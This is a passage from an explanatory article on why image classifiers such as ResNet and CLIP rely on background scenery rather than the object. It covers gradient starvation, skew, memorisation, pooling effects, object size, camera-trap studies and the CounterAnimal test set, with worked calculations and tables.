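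The result also depends on the simple cue having no exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the same kind of stacked images, but let the digit match the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images. At 100%, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong, as expected from Shah and colleagues' result. At 99% and 95%, they had learned the lower half of the image well. A new weighted sum of the network's embedding, trained on images in which the digit was uninformative, recognised the lower half almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone. When the lower half was another digit or a piece of clothing, which is easier to recognise than a car or a truck, this retraining worked even at 100%. So a network whose answers depend only on the simple cue may still have learned the other one.

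### How one cue can hold back another

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, helps explain why a cue learned early can slow the learning of others. An image's influence on the next training step is proportional to the probability that the classifier still gives to wrong answers. With two classes, this probability starts at 0.5. Once an image has a score of 5, the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 99.3%, and the image's influence falls to 0.007, about 75 times less. If the forest alone produced that score, the image contributes very little to learning antlers.

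*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the example of a class in which every image contains one feature and only some also contain a second. The common feature takes most of the available gradient, so the network learns the rare one more slowly, an effect the paper named "gradient starvation". Photographs of deer would fit this description well, with forest as the common feature and antlers as the rare one, since many of them show no antlers.

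*Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the idea into a theory. Each feature has a strength, which depends on the training data and the network, and a response, which measures how much the trained network uses the feature. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two features have different strengths and the training images link them. The proof covers two classes and networks wide enough to be approximated by a weighted sum.

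An experiment with points on a plane shows that a small change in the data can make a network rely on a single feature. The points formed two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When the crescents overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they were shifted slightly so that a straight line could divide them with a narrow gap, the network learned that line and ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different network design and several standard ways to prevent overfitting made no difference.

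The paper's experiment with coloured digits is weaker evidence for starvation. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 90% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. Colour was the better clue during training, so any method that minimises average error would use it.

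*Gradient Starvation* also describes a thought experiment with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can get every position in the book right by following the arrows, and once it does, further training on the book won't teach it chess. According to the paper, learning the arrows is harmful only because the network then fails to learn chess. By the same argument, learning the forest is harmful only when it keeps the classifier from learning enough about the deer. Gradient starvation can even help when new images contain the same dominant feature, because it keeps the network from fitting weak patterns that occur only by chance in the training set.

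### Why exceptions do not correct the classifier

Nagarajan and colleagues studied why classifiers rely on backgrounds even in tasks where they should not. They considered only tasks in which the object fully determines the label, a weighted sum is enough to recognise the object, and the background matches the label only some of the time. These conditions rule out the two simplest explanations, that the object is noisy and that the background is simpler. The team found two other mechanisms that still apply.

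The first, which Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew, comes from differences between the objects. In the calculation above, the object feature had the same strength in every photograph, but some real objects are much harder to recognise than others. In sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more images. They don't prove why, but suspect that a larger set contains more rare and difficult examples.

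This makes the background useful again. Recognising all 4,795 birds in Waterbirds from the bird alone would require large weights, because some of them are difficult. Recognising only the 240 exceptions would require smaller ones. The classifier can therefore save weight by using the background for the typical images, including the difficult ones, and the bird for the exceptions. If r is the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions divided by the size needed to fit all the images, then the weight on the background, w_b, satisfies

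1 − 2√r ≤ w_b ≤ 1/r − 1

Here the background feature is +1 or −1. As exceptions become rarer, r approaches 0 and the lower limit on the background weight approaches 1. If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole set, r is 1 and the upper limit is 0, so the classifier ignores the background. The lower limit is informative only when r is below 1/4. When r is below 1/16, the background weight is above 0.5, so reversing the background changes the score by more than 1, which is enough to make the classifier's narrowest correct answers wrong.

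The second mechanism, statistical skew, arises because the background matches the label in more images than it misleads. At the first training step, every image has the same influence, so the push toward using a feature is the share of images where it matches the label minus the share where it misleads. A feature that always matches gets a push of 1. The Waterbirds background matches in 4,555 images and misleads in 240, so it gets a push of (4,555 − 240)/4,795 = 0.90. Two such background features together would get a larger push than one perfect bird feature.

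The exceptions correct this later, because their loss stays high while the loss on the typical images falls. But the correction is very slow. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's contribution, relative to the object's, shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time. The relative contribution also starts this decline from a higher level when the correlation is stronger.

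To test the second mechanism separately, they made two copies of a set of images, one with a background cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. The two copies together formed the first training set. For the second, they repeated the matching images until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Repeating an image doesn't make it harder to classify, so neither set had the geometric skew. Networks trained on the second set relied more on the background cue than those trained on the first. The experiment isolates the second mechanism, but it used handwritten digits with an added channel that was entirely on or off, and small photographs with a coloured line, so it can't show how large the effect is in ordinary photographs.

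### Memorised exceptions

A large network can also get the exceptions right by memorising details that occur in no other image, without learning what the exceptions have in common. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied models with more than enough capacity to fit every training image. They weighted the rare groups more heavily in training so that all four groups counted equally.

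In one experiment on Waterbirds, classifiers of different sizes were trained on image embeddings from a fixed network. A small classifier with 90 features had an error of 26.6% on the worst group, meaning the kind of image it misclassified most often. Classifiers large enough to make no training errors had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, although their average error was lower. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men were rare, worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for large ones. The large models classified all the rare training images correctly but often misclassified new images of the same kind.

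Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours solutions that memorise as few images as possible. In Waterbirds, a classifier that uses the background has to memorise 240 images, while one that uses the bird but recognises it correctly only 90% of the time has to memorise about 480. Memorising takes additional weight, so the classifier that uses the background needs less of it.

Sagawa and colleagues compared small and large models on simulated data with 3,000 examples, 90% of which followed the correlation between object and background. The object features were much noisier than the background features. The best small model had an error of 28.5% on the group it classified worst, while the error of large models levelled off at around 55%. Large models did better than small ones when the researchers made the groups equal in size or replaced the background features with noise. Large models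 are thus at a disadvantage only if exceptions are rare and the background is a clearer signal than the object.

Sagawa and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently large model can be wrong on at least two thirds of the worst group while a small one is wrong on less than a quarter. The proof assumes that at most one training image in 2,001 is an exception, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds, so the experiments are better evidence for realistic data. In those experiments, though, the small models did well only when the rare groups had extra weight. With ordinary training, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

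### Do the explanations compete?

Gradient starvation and statistical skew overlap, because both occur when images lose their influence on training once the classifier gets them right. Geometric skew and memorisation also overlap. Both result from the tendency of training to find small weights, and in both the classifier uses the background for typical images and handles the exceptions separately.

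The three accounts differ on what is necessary for a classifier to rely on the background. The simplicity bias account requires a background that is easier to learn than the object, and the memorisation account requires an object that is hard to recognise reliably. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that a classifier can rely on the background when neither condition holds. This doesn't refute the other two accounts, since real photographs may well meet both conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that there is no single mechanism, even in the simplest tasks.

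The explanations also imply different remedies. More training would slowly reduce a statistical skew but leave a geometric one in place. Adding different exceptions should help with both, while copying the existing ones would affect only the statistical skew. So far, the experiments that separate the mechanisms use digits, added lines and simulated data, so they do not show how much each mechanism contributes when a network learns to recognize deer from ordinary photographs.

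### Captions instead of labels

A model trained on captions, such as CLIP, can also learn to link scenery to an object. Captions that mention the deer and the forest separately could help the model learn which word goes with which part of the picture, but CLIP's training doesn't require this. It only requires the model to match each image with its own caption and not with the captions of other images. If captions that mention deer usually belong to pictures of forests, the model can lower its loss by linking the forest to the word "deer", just as an ordinary classifier can by linking it to a label.

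Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, prove this for a simplified model. Two quantities, one for the object and one for the background, determine both the image and its caption. The object has average strength 1 and noise level σ. The background has average strength μ and a lower noise level τ, and it matches the object in a share p of the training pairs. The model uses weighted sums to turn images and captions into embeddings, and it is trained on a simplified version of CLIP's loss. It then classifies new images using written class names.

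The proof requires p to be close to 1 and the background to be strong, with μ at least 1 + σ²/2. For a large training set, the share of errors on images with a mismatched background is then at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ(κ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below κ, and

κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²τ²)

For example, if σ is 1, μ is 2, τ is 0.5 and p is very close to 1, then κ is about −0.4, and the model is wrong on at least 66% of the images with a mismatched background. The corresponding formula for matching backgrounds gives an accuracy of at least 98%.

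The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the background is both stronger and less noisy than the object, and CLIP's actual networks are far more complex than the weighted sums it covers. The theorem shows that matching images to captions does not in itself prevent a model from learning the background. It doesn't show that every CLIP model learns the background, or how strongly.

Wang and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment with nine object classes on coloured backgrounds. In training, each class had its own background colour in 80% of the images and various other colours in the rest. In the test images, the classes appeared on colours that had belonged to other classes. The researchers trained existing CLIP models further on these images, either with captions that named only the object or with captions that also named the background colour. For comparison, they trained the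 image part of the same models with ordinary labels. Neither type of caption made the models noticeably more robust than the labels did.

The second type of caption is more interesting because it identified which word belonged to the background. The failure may have occurred because CLIP's text encoder represents language poorly, so Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an idealised encoder that represented the captions perfectly. The models still did about as badly as those trained on labels. The experiment only gave existing models some further training on artificial colours, so it doesn't show what varied captions might achieve over a whole training run on web images.

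## Why can the scenery outweigh an object that is plainly visible?

After training, a classifier's weights are fixed, and its answer depends on how much each cue in a photograph adds to each class's score. A calculation with two cues shows how a forest can outweigh an easily recognisable horse.

### A horse in a forest

Suppose a classifier has to tell deer from horses, which are equally common in its training photographs. Forest appears in 95% of the deer photographs and 5% of the horse photographs. The classifier also has an object cue, such as the shape of the head, which points to the right animal 90% of the time. Assume the two cues fail independently.

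The strength of a cue can be measured in log-odds. For the forest, this is the logarithm of how often it appears with deer divided by how often it appears with horses. Independent cues add up on this scale:

- forest: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in favour of deer
- head shape: ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 in favour of the animal it looks like

If the photograph shows a horse in a forest and the head looks like a horse's, the forest wins by about 0.75. Converted back to a probability, that makes "deer" 68% likely. The four possible combinations are:

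| Head looks like | Scenery | Total log-odds for deer | Probability of deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | Forest | +5.14 | 99.4% |
| Horse | Forest | +0.75 | 68% |
| Deer | No forest | −0.75 | 32% |
| Horse | No forest | −5.14 | 0.6% |

The 68% is correct for the training data. Out of 1,000 deer and 1,000 horses, 950 deer are in forests, and a classifier using only the head cue would mistake 95 of them for horses. Only 50 horses are in forests, and it would identify 45 of them. So of the 140 forest photographs in which the head cue indicates a horse, 95, or 68%, show deer.

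In every row of the table, the more likely animal is the one usually photographed against that scenery. The most accurate rule for the training data therefore always follows the background, and the head only changes how confident the classifier is. This rule is right on 95% of the training photographs, compared with 90% for a rule that uses the head alone. On photographs in which scenery and species are unrelated, the background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, while the head rule's stays at 90%.

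As with the birds in Waterbirds, the classifier goes by the object only if the object's cue is more reliable than the scenery. If the head cue were right 99% of the time, it would count for 4.60, and the probability of "deer" for the horse in the forest would fall to 16%. If it were right only 70% of the time, it would count for 0.85, and the probability would rise to 89%. A horse that is plainly visible to a person can still give a classifier a cue that is right only 70% of the time. The same classifier may go by the animal in a close-up and by the forest in a distant shot.

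### Small objects

The design of many classifiers makes small objects count for less. These classifiers divide the image into a grid, compute a list of numbers for each cell, and average the lists to get the embedding. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* points out that, because the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, the score of the whole image is exactly the average of the scores the cells would get separately.

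Suppose, with invented numbers, that each cell showing the horse gives "horse" a lead of 10 points over "deer", and each cell showing forest gives "deer" a lead of 1 point. If the horse fills a quarter of the image, it contributes 10/4 = 2.5 points to the average and the forest contributes 3/4 = 0.75, so the answer is "horse". If the horse fills a sixteenth, each of its cells still gives "horse" a 10-point lead, but there are fewer of them. The horse then contributes 0.63 and the forest 0.94, so the answer is "deer".

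Measurements from five ImageNet networks fit this explanation. At least one cell on the object gave the right class in about 94% of the images, while the answer for the whole image was right in 78% to 85%. The difference was larger on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. ResNet-50 labelled 7.2% of these correctly, but at least one cell ranked the right class first in 38.9%. This test is lenient, since a single cell can be right by luck.

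A diffusion classifier, which is an image generator used as a classifier, tries to reconstruct the photograph from a noisy version once for each class name. It adds up the error over all pixels each time and picks the name with the smallest total. A large background contains most of the pixels, so it contributes much of the error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that changing the background lowered the accuracy of such a classifier by 15 to 19 points, compared with about 2 points for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

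In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured the effect of an object's size and position. They cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs along their bounding boxes and filled the holes with image-editing software. They shrank each object to one of three sizes and pasted it into the centre or the top right corner of an image 224 pixels wide. The background was either the object's own or one from a randomly chosen class. The table gives the accuracy of two networks in percent. On unaltered photographs, ConvNeXt-Base is right 85.9% of the time and ResNet-50 80.2%.

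| Network | Object width | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 112 pixels | 79.8 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84 pixels | 74.4 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 46.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 56 pixels | 59.6 | 50.1 | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 112 pixels | 72.4 | 70.2 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 84 pixels | 62.2 | 56.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
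| ResNet-50 | 56 pixels | 45.8 | 36.7 | 11.8 | 6.8 |

The wrong background lowers ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy by 12 points when a centred object is 112 pixels wide and by 39 points when it is 56 pixels wide. Size matters much more than position here. Shrinking a centred object from 112 to 56 pixels on a random background lowers the model's accuracy by 47 points, while moving the object to the corner lowers accuracy by 4 to 7 points.

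Position mattered more when the background was especially misleading. For a second set of images, Fatima and colleagues pasted dogs and box turtles onto scenery from classes such as volleyball, canoe and geyser, which ConvNeXt-Base could often name even after the original object was removed. With the animals at 112 pixels, the model's accuracy was 45.4% when they were in the centre and 17.0% when they were in the corner. With the animals at 56 pixels in the corner, it was 1.0%.

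The smallest objects are extreme cases because they fill a sixteenth of the image, while the average ImageNet object has a bounding box that covers about half. Shrinking an object also removes detail, much as blur would, and the experiment can't separate the effect of lost detail from that of lost area. Fatima and colleagues also didn't test partly hidden objects. ConvNeXt-Base labels 59.6% of the smallest objects correctly on their own backgrounds, but some of those answers may come from the scenery alone.

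### Classes with strong scenery

Some objects are small in nearly every photograph of them. Researchers later extended Singla and Feizi's *Salient ImageNet* to all of ImageNet's classes, checking whether the five features that mattered most to a network for each class were part of the object. All five were spurious for 15 classes, including ski, snorkel, hockey puck, seat belt, balance beam and the space bar of a keyboard. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) collected outlines of the objects in these classes and tested what happens when the object is removed.

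Moayeri and colleagues removed the object in much the same three ways as in ImageNet-9, leaving a silhouette, a plain rectangle or tiled scenery in its place. With each method, a network called DeiT, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, still gave the original label for more than half of the images, several times its rate on 20 more ordinary classes. The researchers also retrained the last layer of DeiT and of another network, ResNet-50, to choose among only the 15 classes. DeiT was then right on 96.8% of the whole images and 80% to 84% of those without the object. ResNet-50 was right on 94.3% of the whole images and 67% to 76% of those without the object. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

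In another test, adding random noise to the background often hurt the networks' performance more than adding it to the object, so the networks seem to have relied more on the surroundings than on the skis or the puck. These results apply to 15 classes picked for their strong background cues, not to ImageNet as a whole.

Most of the objects were smaller and further from the centre than those in the ordinary classes. Skis are long and thin, so any square picture of them contains a lot of snow, and a snorkel usually appears with a swimmer. The networks also crop the edges of a photograph before classifying it. This sometimes removed the object completely, so even a correct answer had to be based on the scenery.

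Size doesn't explain every case, since the howler monkeys and baseball players were fairly large and central. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the scenery around them, dense foliage for the monkeys and uniform grass and dirt for the players, is very easy to recognise. In the calculation, a small object lowers the 2.20 for the animal, while distinctive scenery raises the 2.94 for the forest.

The effect of a background also depends on which object is in front of it. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background, always in the centre and at the same size. Twenty ImageNet classifiers then chose among the eight objects. Compared with a plain grey background, grass made almost no difference for dogs, but lowered accuracy by 9 points for horses, 24 for cats and 44 for airplanes. Accuracy for airplanes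 fell by 51 points against buildings but by only 4 against clouds.

The dogs may have had an unfair advantage. ImageNet has over a hundred classes of dog, and Li added up their probabilities. The airplanes are more informative. In COCO, the collection from which the images came, 37% of the photographs of airplanes also show a building, so the combination isn't rare. But log-odds depend on a comparison between classes. A building can still count against "airplane" if it appears even more often with buses and cars. (COCO is not the collection on which the classifiers trained, so this is only a plausible explanation.)

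### Do networks really add up the evidence?

The last step of a typical classifier is a sum by design, but it is less obvious that the embedding can be split into one part for the deer and another for the forest. If it can, the score also splits into a contribution from each, as in the calculation.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested this with 300,000 images, each made by pasting a random object onto a random scene. For each image, they computed embeddings of the object alone, the scene alone, and the combination. They then added the object and scene embeddings and compared the sum with the combined image's embedding using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

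The average was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model that also learns from images and captions. Networks of similar design trained on labelled ImageNet photographs scored 0.72 to 0.75, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone, scored 0.66. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that models trained on captions represent a scene almost as the sum of its object and background.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model can get a high score without adding anything. Suppose the embedding of the combined image were just a copy of the object's embedding and ignored the scene. Its score would be

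√((1 + s)/2)

where s is the similarity between the embeddings of the object and the scene. If the two are unrelated, s is 0 and the score is 0.71. If s is 0.66, the score is 0.91, the same as SigLIP 2's. Zaazou and Thomas themselves note that image embeddings occupy only a "narrow cone" of the possible directions, so s is probably well above 0.

They also ran the test on text, comparing the embedding of a phrase containing two nouns with the sum of the nouns' separate embeddings. One version of CLIP scored 0.90. But the two nouns' embeddings had an average similarity of 0.61 in that version, so the embedding of either noun alone would also score about 0.90 against the sum. The text result is therefore not evidence that CLIP represents the phrase by adding the nouns' embeddings.

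In a more convincing experiment, they pasted one object onto many random scenes and averaged the embeddings. As they included more scenes, the average moved closer to the embedding of the object's name and further from those of the scenes' names. One would expect this if each scene adds its own part to the embedding, since those parts would average out. (They use these averages as targets in a training method that makes models less sensitive to backgrounds.) In a two-dimensional map of CLIP's embeddings of birds pasted onto backgrounds, the images were grouped first by background and then by type of bird.

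In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) found that the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models are only partly sums of separate parts. They also proved that, under idealised conditions, a model can recognise familiar things in every new combination only if its embedding is such a sum and the parts vary in directions at right angles to each other. Among the models they tested, those closer to this pattern did better on unseen combinations.

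A model whose embedding represents the animal and the scenery in separate parts could recognise a deer on a beach without ever having seen one there, because the deer part would be the same as in a forest. The last layer could then give weight to the deer part and none to the forest part. The error arises when the last layer gives weight to both, which ordinary training encourages if deer and forest usually appear together.

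### Where the sum breaks down

Real networks mix information from different parts of the image before they add anything up, so the amount a patch of forest contributes can depend on what else is in the picture. In a pure sum, the patch would contribute the same amount whatever else was there.

The mixing is strongest in transformers, networks in which every part of the image can pass information to other parts. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* found that in two transformer-type networks, at least one background cell gave the object's class in about 90% of the images. When the object was covered, this fell to 36% and 38%, so much of the evidence in the background cells had come from the object. In ResNet-50, whose cells depend more on their immediate surroundings, the figure fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%. The score is still an exact average over the cells, but we can't treat a cell's score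 as the contribution of what that cell shows.

A photograph of a garden spider in its web, from the same paper, shows a stranger interaction. The cells on the web gave the label "spider web", which is a class of its own. When a mask covered the spider, some of them switched to "garden spider". The mask caused this switch, not the spider's absence, because the cells still gave "spider web" when software removed the spider and filled in the gap. They switched only when the mask was added to this edited picture too. The web was the same in all four pictures, so its contribution depended on what was next to it. Covering an object can itself change the label, which complicates many of the tests that rely on covering objects.

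Something similar happens in object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object in an image and name it. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places in a picture of a living room. The detector missed the elephant in some places and called it a chair in one. Adding the elephant also changed the results for objects it didn't touch. The detector missed a cup and a book that it had found before, and it labelled a chair as a couch.

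To see how common this was, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in small steps. They counted a position as affected if the boxes for the original objects overlapped the earlier ones by less than half on average. This happened at 20.6% of all positions, and at 4.5% of those where the pasted object didn't cover part of another object. Most of the disturbance therefore came from partly covering other objects, but some occurred at a distance.

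Surroundings were also more likely to mislead detectors when an object was partly hidden. The visible foot of a cow was labelled a "remote" when it was near a television. In another picture, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Rosenfeld and colleagues blanked everything outside the cat's bounding box, but the label was still wrong. When they also blanked the background pixels inside the box, the label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

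The experiment shows that how a detector labels one object can depend on pixels far away from it, but it doesn't show that the detector had learned which objects belong together. Pasted objects have unnaturally sharp edges, which alone may cause errors. Detectors also discard boxes that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one, so hiding one object can set off a chain of changes elsewhere. Copying an object within the same photograph caused similar errors, so they don't require an unfamiliar combination like an elephant in a living room.

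The two-cue calculation therefore describes the final step well, but everything before it only roughly. It also assumes that the animal's head is equally easy to recognise in every setting. In a real forest, trees may hide part of the animal, which weakens the object cue where the scenery cue is strongest.

### Why high confidence does not help

Ignoring answers the classifier isn't sure about won't reliably catch these errors, because its confidence comes from the same total as its answer, and that total doesn't show which cues contributed to it.

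The deer and horse classifier can be more confident that a picture shows a deer when the picture contains no animal. When an animal that looks like a deer stands in front of a blank wall, which gives no evidence about the species, its head adds 2.20 to the score for deer, and the classifier is 90% confident. In a picture of an empty forest, the trees add 2.94, and the classifier is 95% confident.

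Now suppose that scenery and species are unrelated, and that the classifier answers only when it is at least 90% confident. It then answers only when head and scenery agree, which happens in half of the photographs, and its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. But every answer it gives for a horse in a forest is still wrong. It declines to answer for nine out of ten of these horses. The tenth has a head that also looks like a deer's, so the classifier answers "deer" with 99.4% confidence.

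Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found a similar pattern in trained networks. They used five datasets with known spurious correlations, including Waterbirds, and let the networks decline to answer when their confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets. But in the groups with the lowest accuracy, the networks made many errors with high confidence. On the celebrity photographs, a more confident answer about hair colour in the worst group was more likely to be wrong. On Waterbirds, raising the threshold sometimes increased accuracy in the worst group slightly and sometimes reduced it.

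A dataset of chest X-rays also gave mixed results. The task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network can learn to rely on the tube and then miss the fluid in patients without a tube. Jones and colleagues point out that these patients matter most, because their condition may be undiagnosed and untreated.

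## How many errors does the background really cause?

Changing the background can lower a classifier's accuracy a lot even if the background causes few of its everyday errors. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of deer in forests and 40% of deer elsewhere, and 5% of deer photographs are taken outside forests. Out of 1,000 photographs, it misses the deer in 95 of the 950 taken in forests and 20 of the other 50. If those 50 deer had been in forests, it would have missed 5, so the unusual scenery accounts for 15 of its 115 errors, or 13%. If half of the photographs were taken outside forests, the scenery would account for 150 of 250 errors, or 60%.

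ImageNet-9 and similar tests measure effects like the 30-point fall. The share of errors caused by the background also depends on how often unusual scenery appears in the images being classified. Both the fall and this frequency are hard to measure in real photographs, because photographs with different backgrounds usually differ in other ways too.

### Camera traps at new locations

The photographs from one camera trap all have nearly the same background. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, showing 15 kinds of animal or nothing at all. They trained a network on images that ten of the cameras took on even days. They then tested it on images from the same cameras on odd days, and on images from nine other cameras. In a second version, they cropped each image to a box that paid annotators had drawn around the animal. The table gives the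 error rates without the empty images:

| | Known locations | New locations | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 | 115% |
| Cropped animals | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 | 140% |

Cropping halves the rise in points, but the relative rise gets slightly larger. This is because cropping reduced errors by 57% at known locations and by 52% at new ones. If it had worked mainly by removing unfamiliar scenery, it should have helped much more at the new locations. The similar effect at both suggests that cropping mostly made the animals easier to recognise everywhere. That is plausible, since the network takes images only 299 pixels wide, and a distant coyote fills far more of those pixels after cropping. (Familiar scenery can cause errors too, for example if a camera mostly photographs coyotes and a bobcat walks past.)

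The error on cropped animals still more than doubled at new locations. Some of the increase may come from the scenery left in the corners of the box, but the cameras also differed in lighting, viewing angle and type, with some using infrared and others a white flash. Each location had its own mix of species, although the overall mix in the two test sets was similar. The same individual animals may also have walked past the same camera on odd and even days, which would make the known locations easier. Two of the errors Beery and colleagues show from the new locations have no obvious link to the background. The network labelled one bobcat "cat" in three images in a row and another, in an unfamiliar pose, "raccoon".

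More photographs from the same cameras hardly helped. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half, and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expect that many more than ten would help. These results are consistent with the network having learned the backgrounds of particular cameras, but equally consistent with it having learned their lighting or angle.

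Later papers often treat the experiment as a measurement of the background's effect. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), which covers camera-trap models for British wildlife, attributes the high accuracy at known locations largely to the repeated background. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) more cautiously describes overfitting to backgrounds as the suspected cause of poor results at new sites. The caution is justified because Beery and colleagues compared locations, which differ in more than their backgrounds.

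### Camera-trap results from 2026

Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, tested newer models on the same collection. They first used MegaDetector, a program that finds animals in camera-trap images without naming the species, and cropped the images to what it found. Some of their models had trained on images from the known locations. Others had not trained on this collection at all, so for them every location was new. The table gives accuracy in percent:

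| Model | Trained on the known locations? | Known locations | New locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildCLIP, a CLIP model adapted to wildlife | Yes | 91.7 | 84.5 | 7.2 |
| CLIP with a newly trained last layer | Yes | 78.1 | 67.2 | 10.9 |
| CLIP | No | 39.1 | 34.7 | 4.5 |
| Long-CLIP, a version for longer captions | No | 42.4 | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| BioCLIP, a version trained on living things | No | 21.1 | 14.5 | 6.6 |

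The models in the last three rows serve as a control because they had no chance to learn the backgrounds of the known locations. They also did 4 to 7 points worse on the "new" ones, so the images from the nine new locations seem to be harder in themselves, and part of the gap in the first two rows probably has nothing to do with familiarity. We can't subtract one gap from the other, because the untrained models are much less accurate and a small difference in the mix of species could affect them differently.

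The first two rows also show why the relative rise in error can mislead. WildCLIP's error rises by 87%, from 8.3% to 15.5%, while the error of CLIP with a new last layer rises by 50%, from 21.9% to 32.8%. WildCLIP looks worse by this measure, although it makes fewer errors at both sets of locations and its error rises by fewer percentage points (7.2 compared with 10.9).

Santamaria and colleagues also report a much larger fall, from 84.8% accuracy on African images to 16.2% on the new American locations, for a version of CLIP that they trained further on African camera-trap images. But the African set has 46 classes and the American one 16, and many of the animals are different. CLIP without the African training scored 34.7% on the same American images, so the extra training caused much of the fall. It may have harmed the model's ability to recognise American animals in any setting.

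Accuracy in other regions varies. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites an earlier model trained in the United States that fell to 81.8% on Canadian images of the same species, and another that reached 90% at 227 independent camera stations in Gabon.

Two further studies tested the background more directly, with mixed results. According to *GreenCrossingAI* (2025), Vyskočil and colleagues halved the error at new locations by removing background information. *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) describes networks that look for signs of leprosy in camera-trap images. Cropping to the animal helped all three networks more than giving them the whole image at four times the width and height did, so finer detail doesn't fully explain the benefit. But when the researchers also painted the background inside the crop grey, balanced accuracy (the average of the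 accuracies on healthy and diseased animals) fell. Spotting a disease is a different task from naming a species, and the grey paint may have covered parts of the animal or created an unfamiliar outline.

New locations aren't always the right test either. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that the usual focus on new locations doesn't match what ecologists need, and instead studies long-term use of the cameras. If a team trains a classifier on images from its own cameras and leaves the cameras in place, the scenery will stay roughly, but not exactly, the same. Beery and colleagues alternated days between training and testing because training on earlier images and testing on later ones brought in seasonal changes in vegetation and species.

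### The polar bear on grass

Wang and colleagues studied the effect of backgrounds in ordinary photographs of animals. Their test set, CounterAnimal, has 45 classes and 13,100 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. They started with more animals than the final 45 and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They removed photographs that had wrong labels or damaged pixels, showed several kinds of animal, or showed an animal that was mostly hidden or too small in the picture. They then labelled each background by hand with one of 14 terms, such as snow, grass, water, sky, tree, road or human, leaving out photographs whose background was hard to label.

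Next, they ran one CLIP model on the photographs and let it choose among ImageNet's 1,000 class names. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. Photographs with the background on which the model did best became the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it did worst became the "hard" group. Five examples, with accuracy in percent:

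| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6 | Grass | 70.9 | 26.7 |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6 | Earth | 68.9 | 24.8 |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7 | Sky | 55.5 | 24.3 |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8 | Tree | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9 | Hand | 17.0 | 39.9 |

They also tested other CLIP models on the same photographs. ViT-B, ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-bigG are networks of increasing size, and the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches into which the network divides the image:

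| Network | Training set | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's own | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
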